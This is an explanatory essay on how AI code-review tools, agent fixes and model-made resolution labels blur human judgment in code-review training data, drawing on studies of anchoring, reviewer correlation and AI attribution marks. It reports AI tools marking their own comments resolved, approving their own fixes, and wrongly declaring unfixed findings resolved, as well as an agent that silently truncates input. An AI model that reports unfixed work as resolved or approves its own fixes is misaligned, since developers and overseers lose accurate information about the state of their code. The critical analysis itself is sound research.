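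Bugbot is a code review tool from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor's *Bugbot Autofix* describes agents that fix the problems Bugbot finds and test the changes. By default a developer decides whether to merge the fix, but a team can let the agent push it to the developer's branch "with no interaction required". More than 35% of Autofix changes end up in the pull request.

None of these announcements gives the share of all fix-up commits that agents write. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) gives a partial answer, based on merged pull requests in popular projects in the first seven months of 2025. On average, agents wrote 79% of the commits in a pull request opened by Copilot, Devin, Cursor or Claude Code, and 0.9% in one opened by a person. The 0.9% figure is surely too low, because it counts only commits with an agent's account or an explicit mark.

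### One request, four possible records

To see what an AI-assisted fix does to the data, suppose that the developer hands the request for an upper bound to an agent, which returns this:

```python
def get_users(ids):
    return db.fetch_all("users", ids[:100])
```

The code makes the change requested in the comment, and the database can no longer receive 40,000 ids at once. But a script that sends 40,000 ids now gets at most 100 accounts back and no error message. The developer's own fix, shown earlier, rejected the request with an explanation. Either fix could follow a comment from the reviewer or from a bot.

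| | Human fix | AI fix |
|---|---|---|
| **Human comment** | The reviewer remembers the outage. The developer rejects long lists with an error. | The reviewer remembers the outage. The agent silently shortens long lists. |
| **AI comment** | A bot notices that there is no limit. The developer rejects long lists with an error. | A bot notices that there is no limit. The agent silently shortens long lists. |

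When people write both the comment and the fix, a model can learn something about people from every part of the record. The comment shows that someone who knew the project considered unlimited requests a problem, though it doesn't explain why. The fix shows how a developer chose to repair it. Because the developer could have chosen a different fix, the explicit error is also evidence of their preferences, though only from a single case.

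When an agent writes the fix, the comment that prompted it is still human, so a model would learn just as much about spotting problems. But it would learn the agent's way of fixing them. The commit shows that the developer was willing to accept the shortened list, perhaps after a quick glance, but it doesn't show what the developer would have written, which in this case would have been quite different.

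Meta's developers applied fewer than 30% of the patches they saw, so acceptance there reflects human selection, as it did with the draft comments at Mozilla and Ubisoft. Rejected and edited patches are more informative than accepted ones because they can be paired with the code the developer chose instead. Meta's logs may contain many such pairs, but an ordinary commit history preserves only the final version.

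When a bot comments and a developer writes the fix, a model trained on both can learn how people repair code, but it learns to find only the kinds of problems the bot found. The fix also shows that the developer thought the comment was worth acting on. That adds some human judgment to the data, since developers adopt far fewer suggestions from agents than from people.

When an AI writes both the comment and the fix, a model trained on them learns from other models both what to look for and how to repair it. Human preference enters mainly through the decision to merge. That decision covers the whole pull request, and the developer may not have thought about this particular fix.

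### Who decides that a comment is resolved

A dataset builder also needs a resolution label to show whether the fix answered the comment. People can supply this label. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) began letting developers close a Copilot comment as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". Unlike a plain "resolved" status, these options distinguish a real problem that the team chooses not to fix from a false alarm.

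Two weeks later, GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) announced that Copilot would resolve its own comments. When a developer pushes a commit that addresses one, Copilot marks it resolved the next time it reviews the pull request. GitHub adds a note that Copilot did this, but a dataset that stores only the status will lose the note. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used the status to calculate how often developers resolved comments from AI agents. Anyone who repeats that study on newer data will also be counting some comments that Copilot, rather than a developer, marked resolved.

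Cursor measures Bugbot's quality with labels from a language model. Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that the model checks whether the developer addressed each comment by the time the pull request merged. By this measure, developers resolved 52% of Bugbot's findings in July 2025 and 78% in a later sample of 50,310 public pull requests. Rival products scored between 31% and 63%. The ranking deserves some caution because the post gives no error rate for the model's labels, the products reviewed different pull requests, and Cursor sells Bugbot, the top-ranked product.

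Zhao treats the unresolved findings as false positives. Some of them surely are, but a developer may also postpone a real problem or decide it is too minor to fix. Some resolved findings may also be false positives, since developers sometimes follow a needless suggestion because that is quicker than arguing. These errors could shape the product, because Zhao says the team releases a change to Bugbot if it raises the resolution rate. A forum summary of an earlier Cursor post, *Building a better Bugbot*, mentions about 40 major experiments guided by this measure and an internal benchmark. A team that works this way will gradually favor findings that its judge tends to classify as resolved.

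Bugbot also tracks the status of its findings between commits. In *Bugbot appears to resolve prior inline findings after an unrelated commit*, a post on Cursor's forum, KemalY reported that Bugbot marked an earlier finding as resolved after a developer pushed a commit that changed other parts of the code, although the problem was still there. Someone who appears to work on Bugbot replied that a model compares the code from the time of the finding with the latest version and can wrongly conclude that a developer fixed the problem. They called this a known limitation with no easy fix. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, and the judge that Zhao describes may work differently.

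Researchers also use labels made by models. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) had a language model label 5,652 comments and found that developers addressed 60% of human comments, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of those from several AI tools. Most of the "not addressed" labels are probably correct, because nobody changed the file after 65% of the comments. The model's judgment matters more when the code did change, because the label then depends on whether the change addressed the comment.

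Simple rules can misjudge whether a code change resolved a comment. For *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) wrote small Python programs with known defects and generated 441 artificial histories of attempts to repair them. One rule treated a comment as resolved once someone had changed the lines it referred to, even if they had only reformatted the code. It was wrong in 73% of the cases where the defect remained. Another rule, which checked for defensive-looking code such as extra conditions and error handling, accepted 93% of partial repairs. Alenezi designed the histories to expose such mistakes, so the percentages don't apply to real projects. The study also didn't test a language model as judge, which might do better than either rule.

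### A resolved review with no human judgment in it

GitHub Copilot can now write a review comment, fix the code and review the fix. Suppose a project has turned on automatic reviews, and Copilot comments that the list returned by the user-lookup function has no maximum length. The developer clicks "Fix with Copilot", and the agent adds a limit. Copilot reviews the code again, detects the limit and resolves its own comment. It may also approve the pull request if that option is turned on. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced the option as a public preview, off by default.

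The developer then merges the change. Without the account names and notes, the record shows a specific comment, a prompt fix, a resolved thread and an approval, which a dataset builder would look for in a good example of human review. Yet the developer's only visible contributions were a click and a merge, and the record would look the same whether or not they read everything carefully.

The judge's verdict adds little if the judge misses the same problems as the reviewer and the fixer. The comment "No upper bound" does not specify what should happen to the remaining 39,900 ids. An agent that reads it literally will shorten the list, and a judge that reads it the same way will approve, so the result can be bad even when both work as intended.

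Automatic fixes also undermine the resolution rate as a measure of human opinion. Cursor's measure makes sense when each fix takes a developer effort, because developers usually won't act on findings they consider wrong. If an agent applied every finding, the rate would approach 100% even if half of the findings were false. Cursor is still far from that point, since many Autofix changes never reach the pull request. But Zhao does not report how many of the resolved findings an agent fixed, so some of Bugbot's 78% may come from agents applying its findings automatically.

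### Evidence from tests and later repairs

A defender of such data can reply that code has to work, whoever wrote it. A test runs the program and compares the result with an expected value, so a model's opinion can't change whether it passes. If the agent's fix had broken ordinary lookups, a decent test would have caught it. If the program fails in use, the team may later have to repair it again or revert (undo) the commit. Test results, later repairs and reverts are all better evidence about the code than a model's verdict.

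But tests cover only the cases someone thought of. The shortened list passes every test that uses fewer than 100 ids. Alenezi describes a function that should reject every number below one. The reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and the developer makes it reject negative numbers but not zero. A test based on the reviewer's example now passes, although the problem is only partly fixed.

In Alenezi's experiment, when the reviewer's example was the only test, the method wrongly reported a repair in 37% of the cases where the defect remained. With three tests, the figure fell to 11%. An AI agent that had seen only the comment and the original code wrote tests that did almost as well, with an error rate of 13% against a separately written set of checks. But those checks gave different results from Alenezi's original ones in 7% of all cases, because some comments were ambiguous about what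 a complete fix required. Many comments also concern readability or design, which tests like these can't assess.

A fix can also stop working after the team has closed the comment. For instance, someone may bring the defect back by changing a helper function in another file. In Alenezi's histories, a method that stopped testing after the first success missed every defect that returned. A resolution label therefore describes only one version of the code and may be false a week later.

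Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined 4,505 merged agent pull requests. About 23% were followed within 30 days by another merged pull request that fixed something and edited at least one of the same files. The researchers then checked whether the later change really corrected the earlier one, which left 4.5%. In the same projects over the same period, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agents' merged code therefore seems to need somewhat more repair, although the study did not isolate fixes made in response to review comments.

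Even this evidence depended partly on models. Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the checking, and a human agreed with it on 54 of 60 fixes that it had confirmed. The original agent also opened 70% of the confirmed repairs to agent code, while people opened 27%. A person may well have noticed the fault and asked the agent to correct it, but knowing who opened the repair is not enough to tell whether that happened.

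The search also missed slow repairs and repairs in other files, and it did not look for reverts. A revert shows that a team no longer wanted a change, but the reason may be a missed deadline or a conflict with other work rather than a bad fix. A change that nobody repairs or reverts may still have a problem that nobody has noticed. The shortened list is hard to notice because the function still returns valid accounts and raises no error. The script's owner might discover the missing users months later and work around the problem by sending smaller requests, leaving the agent's fix in place and the comment marked as resolved.

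## What a reviewer's judgment is worth after reading an AI draft

Suppose a dataset contains the comment "Please put an upper bound on the number of ids" under a reviewer's name, followed by a fix that a developer wrote by hand. The comment would read the same in three different cases. The reviewer may have found the problem because they remembered a database outage. A model may have found it, and the reviewer may have confirmed in the database code that nothing there limits the number. Or the reviewer may have glanced at a model's draft and posted it because it sounded reasonable.

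Reviewers who find a problem themselves can give a later model information it lacked. If they check an AI draft instead, their judgment is still useful but covers only the issues the draft raised. Approving a draft without checking it adds almost no human judgment to the data, only the reviewer's name.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake that people make with automated aids, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes in a study of language models that search code for security flaws. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as a reviewer would by posting a false draft comment. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the aid did not flag, as a reviewer would by forgetting to ask for the upper bound because the draft discussed only function names. Anchoring can contribute to both.

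### An experiment with GPT-4 drafts

The most direct evidence on how AI drafts affect reviewers comes from a controlled experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). The 29 developers who took part had an average of 11.4 years of programming experience. All were working professionals except one, a former professional in graduate school. They reviewed small Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 problems, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors, across 12 versions of the programs.

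Reviewers worked under three conditions: with no help, starting from a review written by GPT-4, or starting from a draft that correctly listed every planted problem and nothing else. They could keep, reword or delete GPT-4's comments and add their own. The researchers wrote the list of planted problems themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants that a tool had generated it. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each condition, with the same mix of programs in each.

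| Average per review, unless stated | No draft | GPT-4 draft | Draft listing every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the draft | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Draft issues the reviewer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Distinct lines covered by all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
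| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Reviewer's confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers reported about four more issues with GPT-4's help than without it, but they found no more of the planted problems. The additional issues tended to be minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other issues averaged 1.6. The raters agreed only weakly, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little. GPT-4 also missed some serious problems, including a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

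The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant, so a dataset builder couldn't use either one to identify the reviews that began with an AI draft. Projects are also unlikely to record them.

### The reviewer's own share

The average assisted review contained 11.8 issues, of which 7.1 (about 60%) came from the draft and 4.7 were the reviewer's own. Someone who collected these reviews as human data would mostly get GPT-4's findings. Assisted reviews were also longer, averaging 27.8 sentences compared with 16.3 for unaided ones.

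The difference between the 4.7 issues and the 7.7 that unaided reviewers found overstates how many issues each reviewer missed because of the draft. An unaided reviewer would surely have found some of the issues in GPT-4's draft, and in an assisted review those count as the draft's. The third condition shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Reviewers who started with four issues added 5.6 of their own, more than the reviewers who started with 8.8. They may have searched harder, or the shorter draft may have left more for them to find.

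Tufano and colleagues also report that reviewers kept 89% of GPT-4's issues on average, although 7.1 divided by 8.8 is only 81%. They don't explain the difference. Most likely the 89% is an average of the share kept in each review, which gives a short draft as much weight as a long one. If one reviewer keeps both issues from a draft of two and another keeps 9 of 14, the average of their shares is 82%, but together they kept 11 of 16, or 69%. GPT-4's drafts did vary that much, from no issues to 14. For someone collecting comments, 81% is the more relevant figure, because every comment becomes a separate example.

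### What reviewers overlook

The clearest sign of anchoring is which lines reviewers commented on. An assisted review covered about as many lines as an unaided one, but the 24 assisted reviews together covered 371 distinct lines, 23% fewer than the 484 covered without drafts. The assisted reviewers must therefore have overlapped more. In one Java program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three reviewers with a draft raised only three such issues.

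The results on planted problems are consistent with this but don't prove it. GPT-4's drafts covered 42% of the problems on average, and the final reviews covered a median of 50%. If reviewers had found half of what the drafts missed, they would have reached about 71%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the draft biased the reviewers and that they barely looked beyond it. But GPT-4 and the reviewers may have been good at spotting the same easy problems, in which case a reviewer could search the whole program carefully and still add little to the draft.

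The sample is also small. Each program version had about two reviews per condition, so one unusually thorough reader could noticeably change the count of distinct lines. The researchers estimated that a GPT-4 draft left the odds of finding a planted problem almost unchanged, but the standard error is large enough that the true effect could be anywhere from halving the odds to doubling them. The participants didn't know the programs and had no colleagues waiting for the result. A draft might anchor maintainers less if they know the code, or more if they have forty reviews to finish.

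Human comments can steer reviewers too. *Primers or Reminders?*, by Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, reports an experiment with 85 developers that tested whether earlier comments on a change influence the next reviewer. About 70% of the participants were prone to availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. The influence was partly helpful, because existing comments led reviewers to certain bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. An AI draft can surely help in the same way. The difference for training data is that a colleague influences a few reviews on one project, while one AI product can steer reviewers on thousands of projects in the same direction.

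Evidence from real workplaces is less clear. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) followed three projects at Beko, a home appliance company that introduced a review bot based on GPT-4. The bot left 3.65 comments per pull request. Human reviewers left 0.31 before the bot was introduced and 0.28 afterward, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But human comments roughly doubled on one project, from 0.14 to 0.29 per pull request, fell from 0.37 to 0.08 on another, and barely changed on the third.

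The drop on the second project might mean that people stopped looking for problems, or that developers fixed what the bot found before a colleague could raise it. Without a control group, the comparison can't show which explanation is right. One Beko developer worried that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it", which closely describes an error of omission.

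Some reviewers deliberately let AI direct their attention. In the company survey by Newman and colleagues, 25% of those who described their use of AI in review used it to decide which changes deserved attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, with two versions of a tool. One presented a full AI review at the start, and the other answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the full review, which is also more likely to anchor them, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

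### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Tufano and colleagues didn't plant false claims in the drafts, so their experiment can't show how often reviewers post incorrect comments. No direct replication from 2025 or 2026 appears to exist, but a much larger experiment partly fills this gap. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) had 385 participants accept or reject a proposed code revision. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the revision was labeled as written by a person or an AI.

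Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect. This suggests that the difficulty of checking matters more than who made the suggestion, although participants judged code revisions rather than draft comments. Someone building training data would most want an expert's opinion on complex changes, which is where a reviewer's acceptance is least reliable.

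### Counting reviewers who read the same draft

Dataset builders often treat agreement between people as a sign of quality. If three reviewers independently consider a problem serious, it probably is. The value of their agreement depends on how far their errors are correlated, meaning how strongly they tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. For n equally accurate reviewers, where every pair has correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

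n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how widely the average scatters around the truth. If each reviewer's error has variance σ², the average of n reviewers has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Dividing σ² by that variance gives the number of independent reviewers who would do equally well.

Three reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.6) = 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4 independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers with the same correlation hardly helps, since a hundred count as only 1.66 and the upper limit is 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

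A shared draft can easily produce a correlation of this size. Suppose three reviewers each score how risky the user-lookup function is after reading the same AI draft, which includes its own score. Each reviewer's final score gives the draft's score a weight of 55% and their own opinion 45%. If the draft is as accurate as an unaided person and its errors are independent of theirs, the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²), or 0.6. The table sets an unaided reviewer's error variance at 1.

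| | Error variance of one reviewer | Error variance of the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers without a draft | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Three reviewers who read the same draft | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Three reviewers without a draft, plus the draft as a fourth score | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Each reviewer does better with the draft because they are averaging two opinions. The three together do slightly worse than three people who never saw it, because the draft's errors affect all of their scores. The best result comes from keeping the draft separate and counting it once. If the draft's error variance were half a person's, the three reviewers who read it would reach 0.22 and beat the three without it. The formula therefore gives no reason to avoid a good draft, but it does show that a builder who counts the three scores as three human opinions will be too confident in them.

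No experiment seems to have measured ρ for reviewers who share a draft, but their comments overlap more in the lines they address, which suggests that it rises. The evidence is better on how a reviewer and a model compare when neither has seen the other's work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests in which people had confirmed a bug. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code was merged, and people found the other half later. Counting only its five most important comments, the best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

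These two percentages imply a correlation of about 0.17 between the human reviewers and the model. By the formula, a human review and a separate AI review would count as about 1.7 independent judges. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the test leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet and the researchers sampled equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. Still, the two reviews together caught 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 71.9% for the model alone. Most of that gain would have disappeared if the human had started from the model's comments and looked no further.

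People and models also differ in what they mention. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared the code improvements that human reviewers had suggested in 179 pull requests with ChatGPT's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that the human reviewers had made. It also raised many issues that they had not, and about 40% of those were meaningful.

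Models seem to share more errors with one another. Yang and colleagues combined three separate reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and also combined reviews by three different models. Compared with a single review, three from the same model raised the share of bugs found in the top five comments by an average of 3.5 percentage points, while three from different models raised it by 2.5. If the models had missed very different bugs, the mixed group should have done better. This evidence is only suggestive, because another agent merged the reviews and may have discarded good findings, and the three models were not equally strong.

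One such shared error in the same test involved a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers. A code comment and the pull request's description both stated what a condition was supposed to do, but the code did something else. Every model tested accepted the faulty condition, apparently because each had relied on the same description. Three AI drafts in favor of that change would have been little better evidence than one, and a reviewer who trusted them would have made the same mistake.

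### When the reviewer knows that AI was involved

A clear label might offset some of the anchoring if people reviewed work more carefully when they knew it came from AI. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on code by tracking the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations. Each participant reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each.

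People wrote all of the code before October 2021, and the researchers then planted some faults in it. In two of the four files, a participant saw one or two passages labeled as the work of CodeForgeAI, an invented tool. The label also gave a date and the supposed prompt. Other participants saw the same passages without a label, so any difference in behavior had to come from the label rather than the code.

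Participants looked longer at the labeled code, spending about 5 extra seconds on one six-line passage that normally took 15, and about 15 extra seconds, or 60% more, on a complex 25-line passage. Times differed little for very short passages. However, the distance their eyes jumped between resting points did not change. Khojah and colleagues use this distance to measure thoroughness, since people who read line by line make shorter jumps than people who skim. Many participants said they had reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly, but by this measure they had not.

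That conclusion depends on how well eye jumps measure thoroughness. A reviewer who reads a passage twice at the same pace spends more time on it without making shorter jumps, and the second reading may well catch something. The researchers deliberately did not score how many faults participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped. The label also included a prompt, which 14 of the 32 participants used in their review, some by repeatedly comparing it with the code. Part of the extra time may therefore have come from having a specification to check against, and a label with only "written by AI" might have less effect.

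Twelve participants also said the label changed the criteria they used to judge code. Those who trusted AI tended to expect sound logic and looked for poor style or inconsistency with the rest of the project, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. Comments on labeled code therefore partly reflect what reviewers believe about AI. A dataset builder who combines them with comments on unlabeled code may mistake a change in reviewers' expectations for a difference in the code.

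Experiments on labels have had mixed results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares three. In one, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when a label attributed them to a machine. In another, 28 students who knew that a model had written some code put more effort into checking it and did better on some measures of repair. The third is the experiment with 385 participants, in which labels made no clear difference to what people accepted. These results are compatible if a label mostly affects how people inspect the code and only occasionally changes their decision.

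Reviewers' self-reports are much more consistent. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 61.1% required more evidence to approve AI-written pull requests than human-written ones. If some doubt remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% a human-written one. The eye-tracking results are a reason to treat these answers as what reviewers intend to do, not what they actually do. All of this research concerns labels on code, so it is unclear whether knowing that a model wrote a draft comment would make reviewers read it more critically. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, reviewers knew that GPT-4 had written the draft comments and still kept four out of five.

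### Checking as a form of judgment

A reviewer who reads a correct draft comment, confirms it and posts it has made no mistake, although keeping draft comments has looked like a weakness so far. In the condition where the draft listed only real problems, reviewers correctly kept nearly all of them. They also seem to have put effort into the review, spending an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for unaided reviewers. As models improve, careful reviewers will have to agree with them more often, so it would be wrong to treat every agreement as the same kind of contamination.

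In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89% of the 1,202 people who described how they respond to AI comments on pull requests said they checked whether the comments were valid, but the survey can't show how well they checked.

The share of drafts that a reviewer keeps doesn't show this either. Suppose 80% of a model's draft comments are valid. A careful reviewer who posts 95% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones will post 80% of all drafts, and 95% of the posted comments will be valid. A careless reviewer who posts a random 80% of the drafts will keep the same share, but only 80% of the posted comments will be valid. The 81% that reviewers kept in the GPT-4 experiment could have come from either kind of reviewer, or more likely a mixture.

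Rejected drafts would make the two reviewers much easier to tell apart. Of the drafts the careful reviewer rejects, 80% are invalid, compared with 20% for the careless reviewer. A builder with access to the rejections could have an expert inspect a small sample and estimate how much each reviewer's approval is worth. Ordinary review histories omit rejected drafts, including those from Olewicki and colleagues' tests of RevMate at Mozilla and Ubisoft.

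Edits can also show judgment if they change what the comment claims. If a reviewer changes "consider adding a limit" to "reject more than 100 ids, because a script took the database down last month", the new comment contains knowledge the model did not have. Most of the edits at Ubisoft shortened the draft, which mainly shows that it was too long.

The issues that reviewers add are the closest thing in an assisted review to independent findings. Reviewers in the GPT-4 experiment added 4.7 issues each. These aren't fully independent, since the reviewers had already read the draft and may have searched mostly around the lines it discussed. They are still valuable, because a model trained on them would learn something that GPT-4's draft left out.

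Such additions are likely to matter most where a project's history and conventions are hard to see from the code. When Yang and colleagues repeated their test on two large private codebases, the AI reviewers' detection rates fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those codebases were visible from the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. People were relatively better at catching problems that would make code harder to maintain, while the models were relatively better at catching severe bugs.

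The value of a reviewer's approval of an AI draft depends on what the dataset is for. If the goal is to collect correct comments, a carefully checked draft may be as good as a comment written from scratch, and better than one a person wrote hastily. But the same draft adds very little to a dataset meant to teach a model what people notice, however carefully the reviewer checked it.

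## Telling human from AI contributions

Dataset builders need to know whether an AI drafted a review comment or fix before they can decide how much weight to give a person's approval of it. The best evidence is a record the tool made at the time. Without one, they have to guess from the wording of the comment or the look of the commit.

### Marks that tools leave

An attribution signature is an explicit mark of AI involvement. Some coding agents commit under their own accounts, such as `devin-ai-integration[bot]`. Claude Code mostly works under the developer's name and adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the commit message. Aider, an open-source coding tool, adds "(aider)" to the developer's name. Cloud agents often create branches (separate lines of work within a project) whose names begin with `codex/` or `copilot/`. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*,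 searched public projects for telltale logins, email addresses, author names and co-author lines, and found traces of 29 tools.

Tool logs contain much more than the commit history. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, published the complete record of a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote over several weeks, with 678 user instructions, transcripts of 25 sessions and 210 commits. Leith used the transcripts to trace pieces of code to the instruction or discovery that led to them. In 14.3% of the cases where Claude generated code, the program's tests caught an error in it before any commit, so the error doesn't appear in the commit history. A log like this could show whether a developer pasted a reviewer's comment into an agent, and how many attempts the developer rejected. Few projects publish their logs, though. The closest existing dataset Leith found covers 205 projects, with a median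 of eight sessions each.

### Why a missing mark proves little

Developers can remove most of these marks. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several relevant settings. Claude Code users can replace its attribution with any text. In Cursor, users and administrators can turn off the co-author line. In Visual Studio Code, the default for naming Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases. Such a change can make the number of marked commits jump or drop even if developers work as before.

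Marks also disappear by accident. Many projects use squash merges, which combine all the commits in a pull request into one, and the combined commit may lose the original commits' attribution.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, measured how much a single detection method misses. They searched more than 180 million code repositories for agents' accounts, signatures in commit messages, suffixes on author names and agents' configuration files. In data up to autumn 2025, the combined methods found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching for its account alone found 28,154, or 3.3% of that total. The total is still a minimum because it excludes an unknown number of commits that left no trace.

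Counting pull requests instead of commits ranks the agents very differently. The table compares the census with AIDev, the dataset of labeled pull requests that Duma and colleagues used.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

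The two sources cover somewhat different months, but that can't explain gaps this large. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the gaps to how people use the tools. Codex and Cursor deliver work through pull requests that projects then squash, while Claude Code and Devin commit directly.

The choice of source also affects what kind of work a dataset seems to contain. Among Devin's contributions with a standard type label, new features made up 45% of pull requests but only 21% of commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of pull requests and 46% of commits. Removing agents' pull requests but keeping their direct commits would therefore remove a larger share of the feature work than of the bug fixes.

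Marks can also cause human work to be mistaken for AI work, though less often than the reverse. Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 detections by hand. Those based on an agent's account were all correct. Signatures in commit messages were correct 75% of the time in the 2025 data and 90.5% in the 2026 data, after the researchers had corrected some search patterns. Suffixes and names in the author field were correct 79% and 87% of the time. Some errors came from people named Claude.

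Branch names are more reliable evidence of AI involvement for some tools than for others. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 public repositories from organizations that develop AI. They sampled pull requests whose only link to an agent was a branch name and looked for positive evidence that the agent had been involved.

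| Branch name begins with | Share with positive evidence of the agent |
|---|---|
| `copilot/` | 98% |
| `codex/` | 95% |
| `cursor/` | 49% |
| `claude/` | 42% |

The remaining cases are undetermined rather than wrong, because a person can choose such a name or continue an agent's branch by hand. The low figures don't apply to Cursor and Claude Code in general, since most of their pull requests in the study had stronger marks. Requiring positive evidence lowered the estimated AI share of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026 only slightly, from 16.83% to 16.72%.

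That share had been 3.0% two quarters earlier. It was 0.0% for the first quarter of 2024, when developers already used chatbots and code completion, because neither left a mark the method could find. Bodkin and colleagues also cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Those figures cover internal code, which is not comparable with open projects, and they measure a share of code rather than of pull requests. Still, the difference between 17% and 75% is a reason to suspect that a lot of AI-assisted work has no mark.

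People who label data can miss even explicit marks of AI use. Duma and colleagues found bots among AIDev's human pull requests, and an earlier study cited by Horikawa and colleagues found agent identifiers in 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests labeled as human. Some cases can't be settled. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and its commits had no agent signature. The contributor replied that AI had only provided autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but their endorsement doesn't establish who wrote the code.

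### What dataset filters let through

Builders of pull request datasets mostly rely on account names and keywords. In their dataset, Zhu and colleagues treat an account as a bot if its username starts or ends with "bot" or contains a listed word such as "dependabot", "renovate", "github-actions" or "auto". They also drop pull requests whose titles contain words like "bump", "dependency" or "release", or whose descriptions mention Qwiet, a security scanner.

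These rules suit the bots of ten years ago, which updated software versions on a schedule. As printed, the name patterns would miss accounts called `Copilot` and `cursoragent`, and also `devin-ai-integration[bot]`, because that name ends in a bracket. They would exclude a developer named Talbot, a mistake Bodkin and colleagues avoided by requiring a hyphen, underscore or bracket before "bot" at the end of a name. The title rule would also wrongly discard a person's pull request called "Release the database lock after a timeout".

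For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also built a dataset with the rules of StarCoder2, an earlier open coding model. Those rules remove a pull request if a bot opened it or if all its comments come from bots. This filter alone would keep a pull request with nine bot comments and one "thanks" from a person. The rules also replace usernames with labels like "username_0", so later users of the dataset can't filter it with a better list of bots.

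Adding the names of current agents would fix only part of the problem. Applied to the request for an upper bound on the number of ids, the best possible filter of this kind would do the following:

| What happened | Result of filtering by account name and explicit marks |
|---|---|
| An AI tool posted the comment under its own account | Removed, if the list includes the account |
| The reviewer posted a comment that a model had drafted | Kept as human |
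| The reviewer read a model's draft, then wrote the comment unaided | Kept as human |
| The developer committed a fix that an agent had written | Removed only if the commit still has a mark and the builder checks commits as well as accounts |

### Rules that ask people to disclose

A project can ask contributors to record what the tools leave out. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a page of its contribution rules, asks for a line in this format when an AI tool has helped:

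```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

Under rules released with version 7.0 of the Linux kernel, only a person, not an AI agent, may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The same person is responsible for reviewing all the AI-generated code. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin promised to write the rules down but did not commit to enforcing them.

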